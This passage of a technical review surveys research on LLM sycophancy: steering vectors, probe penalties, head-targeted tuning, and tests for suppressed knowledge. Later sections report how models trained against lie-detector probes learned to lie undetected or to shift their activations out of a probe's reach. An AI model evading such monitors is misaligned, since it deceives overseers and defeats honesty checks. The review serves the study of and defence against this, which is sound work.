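Steering with the same settings helped less on other questions. On MMLU, the flip rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. The instruction did slightly better in Llama, at 58.3%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate fell by less than one point and Llama's by 6.7 points.

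### High probe accuracy and weak steering

Genadi and colleagues steered Gemma's residual stream along a direction that almost perfectly separates replies that give in from replies that don't, but this had almost no effect, possibly because the probe had learned to recognise wording. In their example, the reply that gives in opens with an apology, while the other begins "I understand your doubt, but actually". The probes were already accurate in the early layers, which also fits this explanation.

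Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, checked this directly in similar conversations. On Gemma-3-12B's replies about facts, their activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.98, and a classifier given only the reply's text reached 0.97. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.91 and 0.88. Even a near-perfect probe may therefore provide little information beyond what is already in the text.

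Steering the residual stream can still have a large effect. Baez and colleagues steered it with differences of means and moved the rate of giving in on factual claims across a range of 68 points in Gemma-3-12B and 22 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Genadi and colleagues used probe weights at every location, so their weak residual-stream results may reflect that choice as much as the location. The models also differ in size. Steering the same Gemma-3-4B residual stream with a difference of means would separate these explanations. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no usable direction of this kind, so success in one model may not carry over to another.

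A model that gives in less often also may not give the correct answer. For example, Baez and colleagues count this reply as non-sycophantic, "Okay, I understand you disagree. It's good to question and explore beliefs!" The model neither accepts the user's claim nor repeats the correct one. Genadi's measure is better for studying suppressed knowledge because it grades the second answer itself.

### Where the steered heads attend

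Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 Gemma attention heads with the most accurate probes to the 32 with the least accurate ones. As the model wrote its second reply, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's apology, while the others spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. The researchers suggest that steering reduces the weight of the objection, so the model relies more on its first answer.

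That explanation is plausible, but the attention data don't establish it. The objection and the apology are also the most recent text, so heads that favour nearby tokens would show the same pattern. Adding a vector to a head's output also doesn't directly change where the head attends. If the explanation is right, the heads' attention to the objection should predict which answers steering corrects.

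They also compared their direction with one that Li and colleagues had used to make models more truthful. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction improved both its first and second answers but barely changed the flip rate, while steering with the sycophancy direction reduced flips. The two directions shared about a third of their top 32 heads, and the average cosine similarity within heads was −0.22. We would expect a negative sign if moving toward sycophancy also means moving slightly away from truth. The difference in behaviour is better evidence that the directions differ than the small cosine is, because Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity poorly predicts whether one probe works on another's data.

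### Why an average vector fails on the medical hints

Joswin and colleagues are much more pessimistic about steering. Adding question-specific vectors to plain runs reproduced 63% to 82% of the flips caused by a physician's hint, but adding the average vector reproduced at most 7%. They conclude that this rules out simple vector-based remedies for deference to authority.

Their prompt format explains much of this failure, because the hints name different letters. Suppose that the vector for a question has a part c that is common to all hints, plus a part that moves the answer from one letter to another:

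v = c + (code for the hinted letter) − (code for the correct letter)

If correct and hinted letters are spread evenly over A to D, the letter codes cancel in the average and only c remains. Adding c to a plain prompt therefore can't steer the model toward B rather than C. If c means something like "use the option the speaker named", as the work of Chen and colleagues on opinion heads suggests, it has nothing to refer to in a plain prompt, where no speaker names an option. A large common part does survive the averaging, since the average's length at the tested layer in Gemma-2-9B was 61.2 for physicians and 40.6 to 44.7 for the three less senior speakers.

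Steering with an average vector is easier when the pushback is content-free, because the user objects in much the same way each time, the model's first answer is already in the conversation, and the vector only has to make the model less likely to abandon it. Genadi and colleagues also tried to remove agreement from runs with pressure, while Joswin and colleagues tried to create agreement in runs without it. Subtracting Joswin's average vector from the hinted runs would be closer to what Genadi and colleagues did.

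A second test in Joswin's paper shows that the letters can't be the whole explanation. The researchers subtracted the activations under a first-year student's hint from those under a physician's hint, then added the difference to runs with less senior speakers. The hints all named the same wrong letter, so a general signal to trust the speaker more would have had an option to apply to. Adding each question's own difference again pulled accuracy down toward the level seen with physicians, while adding the average difference had a negligible effect.

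This may be because Joswin and colleagues intervened at the crossover layer, where the hinted letter is already ahead. A signal about the speaker's authority could have affected the answer several layers earlier, leaving mostly a preference for one letter at the crossover layer. Adding the average physician-minus-student vector at earlier layers would test this explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues have since used attribution-guided steering to reduce agreement with authority claims. Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt they tried. For example, when an authority's wrong claim came before the question, steering lowered the rate in Llama-3.1-8B from 76.5% to 24.3%. Joswin's result is therefore better read as showing that one kind of average failed at one depth.

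### Separating false agreement from true agreement and praise

A useful steering vector should stop a model from agreeing that 18 − 12 = 5 without making it deny that 18 − 12 = 6. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is possible. The researchers used arithmetic and simple facts to build separate difference-of-means vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement (where the user is right) and exaggerated praise.

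They count a model as knowing an answer only if the correct answer is at least e (about 2.7) times as probable as its nearest rival and appears in at least 80% of 50 samples. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, but the similarity falls to 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise stays nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

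In the steering experiments, each vector mainly changed the behaviour it targeted. Averaged over layers, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points in Qwen3-30B and other behaviours by at most 1.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed sycophantic agreement by 7.1 points and other behaviours by at most 0.6.

This selectivity is weaker evidence than it looks that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because of the screening, the unsteered model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement upward and genuine agreement downward. A general "agree more" vector would also have raised only sycophantic agreement, since agreement with true claims had no room to rise. The same vector reversed would have lowered only genuine agreement, since agreement with false claims had almost no room to fall. Vennemeyer and colleagues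 found the same pattern after removing the other behaviours' directions, but the limits on how far agreement could move remained.

Their test on unscreened TruthfulQA questions is more informative, because the model agreed with false claims 49.8% of the time before steering. Steering away from sycophantic agreement lowered this to 45.3%, a relative fall of about 9%. Agreement with true claims fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, or about 3%. The vector seems to affect sycophantic agreement more than agreement with true claims, but it left most of the sycophancy in place.

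*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), however, found that steering with a similar difference-of-means vector reduced agreement with correct statements as well as sycophantic agreement. The model's activations distinguished the two, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both. A steering vector can therefore affect both kinds of agreement even when the model represents them differently. To test whether a vector is selective, researchers need to start with models that agree with some true and some false claims, and report both rates after steering.

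The evidence that praise can be separated from agreement is stronger. In Llama-3.1-8B, the praise vector changed praise by 38.8 points and neither kind of agreement by more than 7.9. Removing flattery this way may therefore not stop the model from accepting false claims.

### What a recovered correct answer proves

If steering changes the answer in the opinion run from hydrogen back to helium, the word "helium" must have come from the model's own weights or the prompt, as it does when researchers ablate the opinion heads. A vector averaged over many unrelated questions is unlikely to have supplied it.

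The recovered answer doesn't show whether helium was active before the researchers intervened. Under biased retrieval, steering may weaken the opinion's signal before the later heads act, so that they select helium for the first time in that run. Under override, steering could instead keep the opinion from overriding a helium answer that was already ahead. The result would be the same in both cases, so it shows only that the model can still produce helium under intervention.

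After pushback, a steered model may just repeat its correct first answer, which is still in the conversation. In one of Genadi's examples, steered Gemma still apologises for its answer about the T-Rex and then gives the same correct answer again. Repetition can't explain the ten extra corrections in Gemma, since its first answers to those questions were wrong. These corrections suggest that steering can help a model reach answers it hasn't already written, though ten questions is a small number, and these weren't cases of sycophantic agreement.

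Researchers could prevent the model from copying its correct first answer by replacing that answer with a wrong one, using questions the model reliably gets right. If the steered model repeats the planted error after pushback, steering has made it stick to what it wrote. If it returns to the correct answer, it has retrieved that answer again from the question.

For single-turn opinions, the depth of the intervention matters more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the answer's letter normally reaches the last position from layer 17 onward. Recovery from steering at layer 12 is weak evidence about the unsteered run, because the heads that select an answer haven't acted yet. If a vector with no information about the individual question still restored helium at layer 25, the model would have few layers left in which to look up the answer again, so it would be more likely that the unsteered run had also represented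 helium.

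## Training against sycophancy with probes and selected heads

Researchers have to apply a steering vector every time the model runs, whereas training changes the weights permanently. They can guide that training with measurements of the model's internals, either by using a probe's score to penalise sycophantic responses or by finding the attention heads behind the behaviour and training only those.

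### Subtracting a probe's score from the reward

Preference training often relies on a reward model, a second language model that learns from human comparisons how to score responses. If the people comparing responses favour agreement, the reward model may score agreement too highly. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, left the reward model as it was and corrected its score. They trained a linear probe on the reward model's own activations to recognise sycophantic responses, then subtracted the probe's score:

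corrected reward = R − λ · S

The corrected reward is R − λS, where R is the original reward, S is the probe's score (positive for sycophantic responses), and λ sets the size of the penalty. In an invented example, a flattering response has R = 3.0 and S = 2, while a candid one has R = 2.6 and S = −1. With λ = 0.3, their corrected rewards are 2.4 and 2.9, so the candid response gets the higher reward.

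The researchers trained the probe on about 400 labelled examples. A probe trained only on survey questions about opinions would have penalised all agreement, so they added film reviews whose tone the user had judged rightly or wrongly. For these, they counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. At the layer they chose, the probe classified 94% of test examples correctly. They set λ so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same request.

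For the main test, a chat model called OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the researchers kept the comment with the highest reward. This procedure is called best-of-N sampling. They compared the comments with those the model gave when the user expressed no view:

positivity gap = share of comments that were more positive when the user liked the poem − share that were more positive when the user disliked it

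A model that ignored the user would have a gap near zero, while Starling-LM, a related chat model, had a gap of 63 points. As the number of candidate comments rose, the gap grew when the researchers selected comments with the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, and shrank when they used the corrected reward. Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, reduced the gap even without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

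This is evidence that a probe can help select less flattering comments, but Papadatos and Freedman didn't train OpenChat on the corrected reward. OpenChat's weights never changed, so it couldn't learn to evade the probe. The probe also used the reward model's activations, which don't show what OpenChat represents. Because feedback on a poem has no correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the penalty recovers suppressed knowledge.

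The probe may have measured tone rather than sycophancy in this test. Its training examples about poems contrasted neutral feedback with positive or negative feedback that matched the user's view, so a probe that penalized any positive or negative comment would also narrow the gap. The researchers could check this by scoring comments on poems about which the user had said nothing. If the probe penalized enthusiastic comments just as heavily there, it would be responding to tone.

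### Training only selected heads

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, took the other approach, which they call pinpoint tuning. They studied cases where the user objects to an answer without giving a reason, after which Llama-2-13B abandoned 81% of its correct answers. To find the heads responsible, they used path patching. They replaced each head's output with the output it produced when the user instead wrote "I do think that is true, are you sure?" and measured how much this reduced the model's tendency to begin its reply with "Apologies" instead of "Yes".

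About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with averages, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%, while accuracy after the challenge rose only from 30% to 44%. The smaller gain in accuracy is unsurprising because they had selected the heads for their effect on the apology, not the answer.

They then trained just the top 64 heads of Llama-2-13B and froze the rest of the model. The training conversations showed an assistant that keeps a correct answer when challenged and corrects a wrong one. For comparison, they trained all the weights on the same data. The table shows the share of correct answers that each model kept after a challenge, along with its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

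| Model | Kept: untrained | Kept: all weights | Kept: selected heads | GSM8K: untrained | GSM8K: all weights | GSM8K: selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 80.0% | 80.3% | 24.7% | 14.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 18.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% | 33.9% | 25.3% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 23.7% | 86.1% | 91.3% | 49.5% | 45.3% | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6% | 78.5% | 84.7% | 42.6% | 32.5% | 43.8% |

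Training only the selected heads worked at least as well against pushback as training all the weights, and it did much less damage to the models' other abilities. In Llama-2-70B, training all the weights cut the score on a programming test from 37.8% to 8.9%, while training the selected heads lowered it only to 36.6%.

Much of this advantage doesn't depend on which heads are trained. When Chen, Huang and colleagues trained 64 randomly chosen heads in Llama-2-13B, the model kept 74.1% of its correct answers on average, a gain about four fifths as large as with the selected heads. Its overall accuracy after a challenge was 45.9%, compared with 47.6% for the selected heads, a difference not much larger than the variation between random choices. They also tried LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. The LoRA-trained model kept 79.7% of its correct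 answers and scored slightly higher on GSM8K than the model trained with pinpoint tuning. Limiting how much of the model changes may explain most of the protection against side effects, with the choice of heads adding a smaller benefit.

The trained model may also have become more reluctant to change any answer, right or wrong. With only its top eight heads trained, Llama-2-13B kept 37.5% of its correct answers when challenged and corrected about 36% of its wrong ones. With 64 heads trained, it kept 86.7% of its correct answers but corrected only about 13% of its wrong ones. The correction rates are approximate because they are inferred from the reported accuracies before and after the challenge, which are averages over several datasets. The training data included corrections of wrong answers, but the model seems to have learned mainly to stand by its first answer.

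The effect hardly carried over to another kind of pressure. On survey questions about politics, philosophy and language research, where the user stated a view, Llama-2-13B agreed with the user 83.5% of the time before training and 81.3% after pinpoint tuning. These questions had no settled answers, so they don't measure sycophantic agreement in the strict sense. But the small change fits the later finding by Chen, Ying and colleagues that responses to pushback and to stated opinions depend on largely different heads.

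Two other later studies give reasons to be cautious about treating a head as the source of a fault. Gupta and colleagues restored base-model weights in the heads that follow wrong hints, but this barely helped. Sun and colleagues trained a correction for their decision heads, but it had side effects on web searches.

After pinpoint tuning, Chen, Huang and colleagues repeated the path patching and found that the five most influential heads now had less effect on the apology. One head's effect dropped from 3.77% to 0.64%. This confirms that the training weakened the connection it targeted, but doesn't show whether the model now represents the correct answer more strongly or just apologises less.

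### What remains after sycophancy falls

Pandey looks for signals that remain after training. His largest comparison is between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which he describes as having the same base weights but different post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in Llama-3.1 to 3.5% in Llama-3.3. The number of heads that ranked near the top for judging both a user's opinion and a bare statement fell only from 57 to 51, out of 72.

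Projecting out the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 10.5 points in the older model and by 27 points in the newer one. Pandey concludes that post-training masked the circuit without removing it and left it "more causally accessible".

The two head counts don't show that the same heads survived, because Pandey computed the overlap between the two tasks separately in each model. The 57 heads in one and the 51 in the other could be different sets. That seems unlikely if the base weights are the same, and comparing the two lists would settle it.

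The projection result has a simpler explanation than masking. This direction helps the models object to wrong opinions, so the larger effect of removing it from Llama-3.3 suggests that the newer model relies more on it to object, as we would hope after training against sycophancy. Removing the direction also didn't bring back the old behaviour, since Llama-3.3 without it agreed with about 30.5% of wrong opinions, fewer than the 39% that Llama-3.1 agreed with when the direction was intact.

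Zephyr-7B is a version of Mistral-7B with further preference training, which made it 3.6 times as sycophantic. Yet the correlation between head importance in the two tasks was almost the same before and after, at 0.846 and 0.848. Pandey counts this as a second case of persistence. It is, but it also shows that the correlation stays about the same whether sycophancy rises or falls, so it can't be used to tell how training changed sycophancy.

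The shared heads seem to exist before post-training. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven of the top 15 heads were the same in both tasks, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Chen, Ying and colleagues likewise found that most opinion heads are already present in a base model, although the opinion heads and the shared heads probably do different things.

### A controlled test with sham training

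Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of training against sycophancy, because developers change many things between versions. Pandey therefore trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies to trivia prompts. When the user was wrong, the preferred reply disagreed and gave the correct answer. When the user was right, the preferred reply agreed. As a control, he gave each model sham training on the same prompts, with the preferred and rejected replies swapped at random.

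He then repeated his transfer test, in which a probe trained on user opinions judges bare statements:

| | Agreement with wrong opinions, before and after | Probe AUROC before | After training against sycophancy | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% to 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% to 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Sycophancy fell by 93% in Mistral and 46% in Gemma, while the probe's scores stayed within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The test of behaviour was small, but the drop in Mistral is too large to attribute to chance. The rates are consistent with a test set of 50 wrong opinions, of which Mistral would have accepted 14 before training and one afterwards.

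The sham training is a good control for the possibility that any training would disturb the probe, but we can't use it to determine whether the stable score reflects masking. A model that succeeds in the real training has to agree with right opinions and reject wrong ones, so it needs a signal that distinguishes them. That signal would persist whether training taught the model to use it properly or only covered up a tendency to agree.

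Training changed the models internally in ways the probe did not detect. Before training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral widened the gap between its responses to true and false statements by 11%. After training, the same removal shrank the gap by 18%. Pandey interprets this as a closer link between the two tasks. So even when a probe works equally well before and after training, the model may use the information the probe detects quite differently.

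### What would show that sycophancy is only masked

The components that persist in these experiments respond to falsehood, and silencing them makes most of the models more sycophantic. Even a model that had lost all its sycophancy would still need them. To show that sycophancy was masked rather than removed, researchers would have to find that the components producing agreement also persist and that something else now suppresses them.

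After training Llama-3.1-8B against sycophancy, researchers could check whether its opinion heads still carry the user's choice to the last position as strongly as before. If they do, researchers could look for a later component that blocks this signal. Removing that component should restore the old rate of agreement on questions the model reliably answers correctly. The removal should also increase agreement much more than the same removal in a model that was never sycophantic, since damaging a model's ability to object could make almost any model agree.

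Because Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same architecture, researchers could also copy groups of weights from the older model into the newer one. If copying a few heads or layers restored most of the sycophancy, that would show where the relevant change occurred. Brief retraining is another test. A model that relearns sycophancy from a handful of examples, much faster than a comparable model first learns it, has probably kept some of what it needs to be sycophantic. A stable probe score would not establish any of these results.

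### Learning to get past a lie detector

A model trained against a probe may learn to produce a low score without giving up the behaviour, a risk that best-of-N sampling largely avoids. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive replies to test whether training has this effect. In one example, a company's finance chief asks about problems with an app, and the assistant either reports an incident described in its instructions or denies that anything happened.

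They trained a linear lie detector on 5% of the data and used it to label the rest. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful reply 1 and a detected lie −1. The researchers turned these rewards into preferences with

P(lie preferred) = exp(reward of lie) / (exp(reward of lie) + exp(reward of truth))

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time, and a detected one about 12% (the paper gives 5%, but that doesn't follow from its formula). This imitates raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood unless something alerts them to it, which is close to the conditions that could teach a model to flatter.

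The outcome depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several replies and learns from their rewards, the model lied in 8% of its replies when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. Almost all of the lies in the second case escaped detection. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model could keep the model honest even when the detector caught only about 70% of lies.

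Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired replies, was safer than GRPO and kept the rate of lying below 25% with detectors of realistic accuracy. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. A model trained with GRPO can learn which of its own lies get past the detector, while DPO doesn't provide that feedback.

The detector read the original model's activations as that model processed the reply, never those of the model in training, so the trained model could evade it only by changing its wording. This is therefore not evidence that models hide their knowledge from probes. When the penalty for drifting was very weak, the replies all began with the same odd template about "responding with caution". The probe penalty of Papadatos and Freedman would have the same weakness if someone trained a model on it, because their probe also reads the activations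 of a separate model.

### Moving a signal out of a probe's reach

If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can also learn to evade it by changing those activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the probe's score is the first, with a positive score meaning "dishonest". A dishonest reply with activation (3, 0) scores 3. Training could change the activation to (−1, 3) without changing the reply. The probe would then classify the reply as honest, although a new probe could still identify it as dishonest from the second number.

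*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stay fixed with probes that the researchers keep updating during training. The penalty for each token is

max(0, 1 + z)

where z is the probe's score, so it disappears once z falls to −1. A second term discourages changes in the model's replies to ordinary requests. In experiments on harmful requests, models trained against fixed probes soon satisfied the probe but continued to comply. Updated probes reduced harmful replies substantially.

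The study also trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes for dishonesty, and the model became more honest on a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure. In one example close to sycophancy, a user who is sure that the T. rex never existed asks for an article proving it. The original model writes the article, while the trained one objects that the evidence for the dinosaur is overwhelming. A new probe could still detect dishonesty in the trained model about as well as in the original.

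Even with an updated probe, a model may not learn the intended behavior. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The reply was harmless, but the model hadn't refused the request. Similarly, a model trained this way against sycophancy might avoid the user's claim without giving the correct answer.

How the probe is used in training may also matter. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose which of a small model's replies to prefer, then trained the model with DPO. Toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and new probes could still recognise toxicity with an AUROC of 0.926. When they chose the replies with a text classifier instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but the new probes' AUROC was only 0.770. Training on outputs alone may therefore make a signal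 harder to read, even though it doesn't target the probe. The experiment used a single training run and 100 test prompts, so the difference needs to be replicated.

A fixed probe can also misclassify inputs when the model still contains the information the probe was trained to detect. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies when reinforcement learning teaches models to bluff, trained a probe to distinguish problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, then applied it unchanged to models after further training. In ten runs where training went wrong, the average score for problems without a derivable answer had become positive, so the probe's original cutoff would classify a problem with that score as "derivable". But problems with a derivable answer scored higher still, and the AUROC remained between 0.92 and 0.99. Moving the cutoff would have restored most of the probe's accuracy.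 Cundy and Gleave found something similar in their deceptive model, where many lies scored below the detector's cutoff but well above truthful replies.

A signal that a probe can still read after training doesn't show whether a model has become honest. An honest model still has to distinguish true claims from false ones, and a model that has learned to evade one probe may remain readable to another. To test for sycophantic agreement, researchers would have to score the model's answers, using questions it reliably gets right and users who are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This would detect a model that keeps accepting false claims in new wording because it learned only to evade the probe, or one that rejects true claims because it learned only to disagree.

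## Checks needed before a readable answer counts as suppressed knowledge

Suppose a researcher uses questions that a model reliably answers correctly, and trains a probe that picks out helium in the opinion run while the model writes (B), hydrogen. Suppressed knowledge would explain this, but so would several other possibilities, each of which needs a different test. The probe may have learned the task by itself, or it may be responding to the wording of the prompt. The model's answer scores may already put helium second, in which case a probe isn't needed to find it. Or helium may be readable at a place where no later layer uses it.

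### A probe that learns the task by itself

A flexible probe with enough training examples can learn to produce the right labels from almost any activations that preserve the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word's part of speech. As a control, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The measure is

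selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammatical labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high score on the real labels is weaker evidence about ELMo because the network was also much better at memorising random labels. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real labels.

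Random labels are an imperfect control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they create a trivial task unlike natural language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control always gives it the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when probes used activations from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the activations, and low selectivity doesn't prove that the probe's accuracy comes entirely from its own learning.

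The control also needs adapting for sycophancy. Hewitt and Liang's probes could benefit from memorising because the same words appear in training and testing, but a question about helium normally appears only once. A probe trained on fully shuffled answers will therefore score at chance on new questions, which is reassuring but an easy test to pass. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for instance, average control accuracy on three artificial tasks stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the baseline.

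The relation between the user's letter and the correct one does recur in sycophancy data. If the user is always wrong, a probe can score 33% by ruling out the user's letter and guessing among the rest. A better control would shuffle the correct letters only among runs where the user named the same letter. This keeps the shortcut but breaks the link between each question and its answer, so the probe's lead over the control measures how much the probe detects beyond the shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for position in the text, shuffling success labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC exceeds the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

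Researchers can also hold out whole topics, for example by training the probe on biology questions and testing it on physics questions. This shows whether the probe has learned facts or vocabulary specific to its training topics.

Even a probe that generalises reflects how it was trained. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained two probes on activations from the same layers of a reasoning model solving mathematics problems. One probe tended to rate failed attempts that one step had made unrecoverable as more likely to be correct than failed attempts the model could still have rescued. The other probe tended to rate them as less likely. Neither ordering can be called the model's own assessment without further evidence.

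### Wording, plausibility and the coming answer

A correct option may sound more natural than a wrong one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much this can contribute to a probe's score. They gave Qwen3-0.6B a numbered list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. A probe on the model's activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.962. When they removed the premises, which makes it impossible to tell whether a conclusion follows, the AUROC fell only to 0.817.

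Much of the original score therefore came from the conclusions alone. For invalid conclusions made by adding a negation, the probe scored 0.933 without the premises. But when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with their roles swapped, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The role-swapped examples are therefore much better evidence that the model compared the conclusion with the premises.

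The corresponding test for helium would delete the question but keep the four options and the user's remark. If a probe still picked helium, it would be responding to how the options look.

Text baselines test whether a probe finds more than the written text already reveals. Subhnil and colleagues compared a probe that predicts whether a model's final answer is correct with a classifier that sees eleven features of the written reasoning, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracks. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 in both models they tested, while the text classifier reached 0.78 in one and 0.77 in the other. They had decided in advance to credit the activations only if the probe led by at least 0.05, and it didn't. Villuri and colleagues found that text features did better than a probe when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own conclusions. Ten surface features of the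 text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe.

This comparison is only informative if the baseline is strong. Duszenko and colleagues also tried to predict sycophantic sentences from the presence of the word "user", which was right only 50% to 56% of the time. They took this as confirmation that vocabulary doesn't explain their probes' accuracy. But one keyword's failure is weak evidence about vocabulary as a whole, and their own word-count baseline was clearly less accurate than the probe in only one of four models.

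A probe may also detect the answer the model is about to give, as seems to have happened in the medical experiment where probes scored far below chance. Ying and colleagues help rule this out by building pairs in which the model agrees once with an expert who is right and once with an expert who is wrong.

### Information the answer scores already contain

A model that writes (B) has also computed logits for A, C and D. If D (helium) is a close second and A and C are far behind, anyone who can see the logits can identify helium as the likely alternative without looking inside the model. Comparing a probe only with the letter the model chose leaves out the information in the logits.

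Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, state the problem formally. Let Z be the correct answer, R the residual stream at the last position just before the output step, S the logits of the candidate answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest logit. The conditional entropy H(Z | R) measures how uncertain an ideal observer would remain about Z after seeing R. Since the model computes S from R, and Ẑ depends only on S, neither step can add information about Z:

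H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

A probe that is more accurate than the model's chosen answer shows at most a gap between the two ends of this chain. The answer scores lack information only if there is a gap in the first step, between R and S.

Their counterexample has two equally common classes, 0 and 1. The state records the class exactly, so R = Z, and the two logits are

S = (0, Z − 2)

If the correct class is 0, the logits are (0, −2), and if it is 1, they are (0, −1). Class 0 always has the higher logit, so the model gets every example of class 1 wrong. A probe on R gets all of these examples right, but this doesn't show that the knowledge is missing from the logits, because the second logit also identifies the correct class. H(Z | R) and H(Z | S) are both 0 bits, while H(Z | Ẑ) is 1 bit, so all the information is lost when the model picks the class with the higher logit.

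The inequality applies to the state just before the output step, but researchers usually probe a middle layer. Attention heads in later layers can bring information to the last position from other positions, so the logits may contain information that the middle layer lacked there. The inequality also assumes ideal decoders, and trained ones can miss information that is present.

Ravulapalli and Chadha tried the comparison on Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt listed six pairs of names and tasks, added distracting text, and asked for the task that went with one name. They trained one decoder on the final state and another on the logits of 25 candidate tasks. On 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the state decoder found the correct task 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. The state showed no advantage, but neither decoder clearly beat the 16.7% expected from picking one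 of the six listed tasks at random, so the test had little chance of finding hidden information. In a separate experiment on tracking a variable through Python programs, probes often recovered the correct value when the model got it wrong, but they didn't beat the model's own logits in any of six models.

Sycophancy researchers could make a simple version of this comparison with data they already have. On questions where the user's opinion flipped the answer, they could rank the three letters the user didn't name by their logits. By chance, the correct letter would come first a third of the time. If it came first 80% of the time, and a probe limited to the same three letters was also right 80% of the time, the probe would add nothing. If the probe did much better than the ranking, that would be evidence of information that the logits don't show, although a decoder trained on the logits would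 be a stricter comparison.

### A hidden answer or a shifted threshold

Villuri and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to their logic questions. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were invalid, but Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every one. They compared its activations with the margin, which is the logit of YES minus the logit of NO:

| Model | Correct answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe |
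|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model's margin was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. It was just positive every time, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. When the researchers moved the cutoff between YES and NO from 0 to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect, because it moved the average margin close to zero. (The 8-billion-parameter model's low score has a more mundane cause, as 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.)

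When a model's answers look uninformed, comparing the margin with the probe can have three outcomes. If the margin separates right from wrong, the threshold is the problem. If only the probe does, the model has information that its answer scores don't reflect. If neither does, the researchers have found no such information.

The logic questions mostly fall under the first outcome. To test the others, the researchers described an ant moving around a grid and asked whether it ended at a given position. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths with the same number of steps, so the position alone gave no clue to the answer. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUROC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which suggests some concealed knowledge. On paths of four to six steps, the scores were 0.54 and 0.58, so the model had little knowledge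 to conceal.

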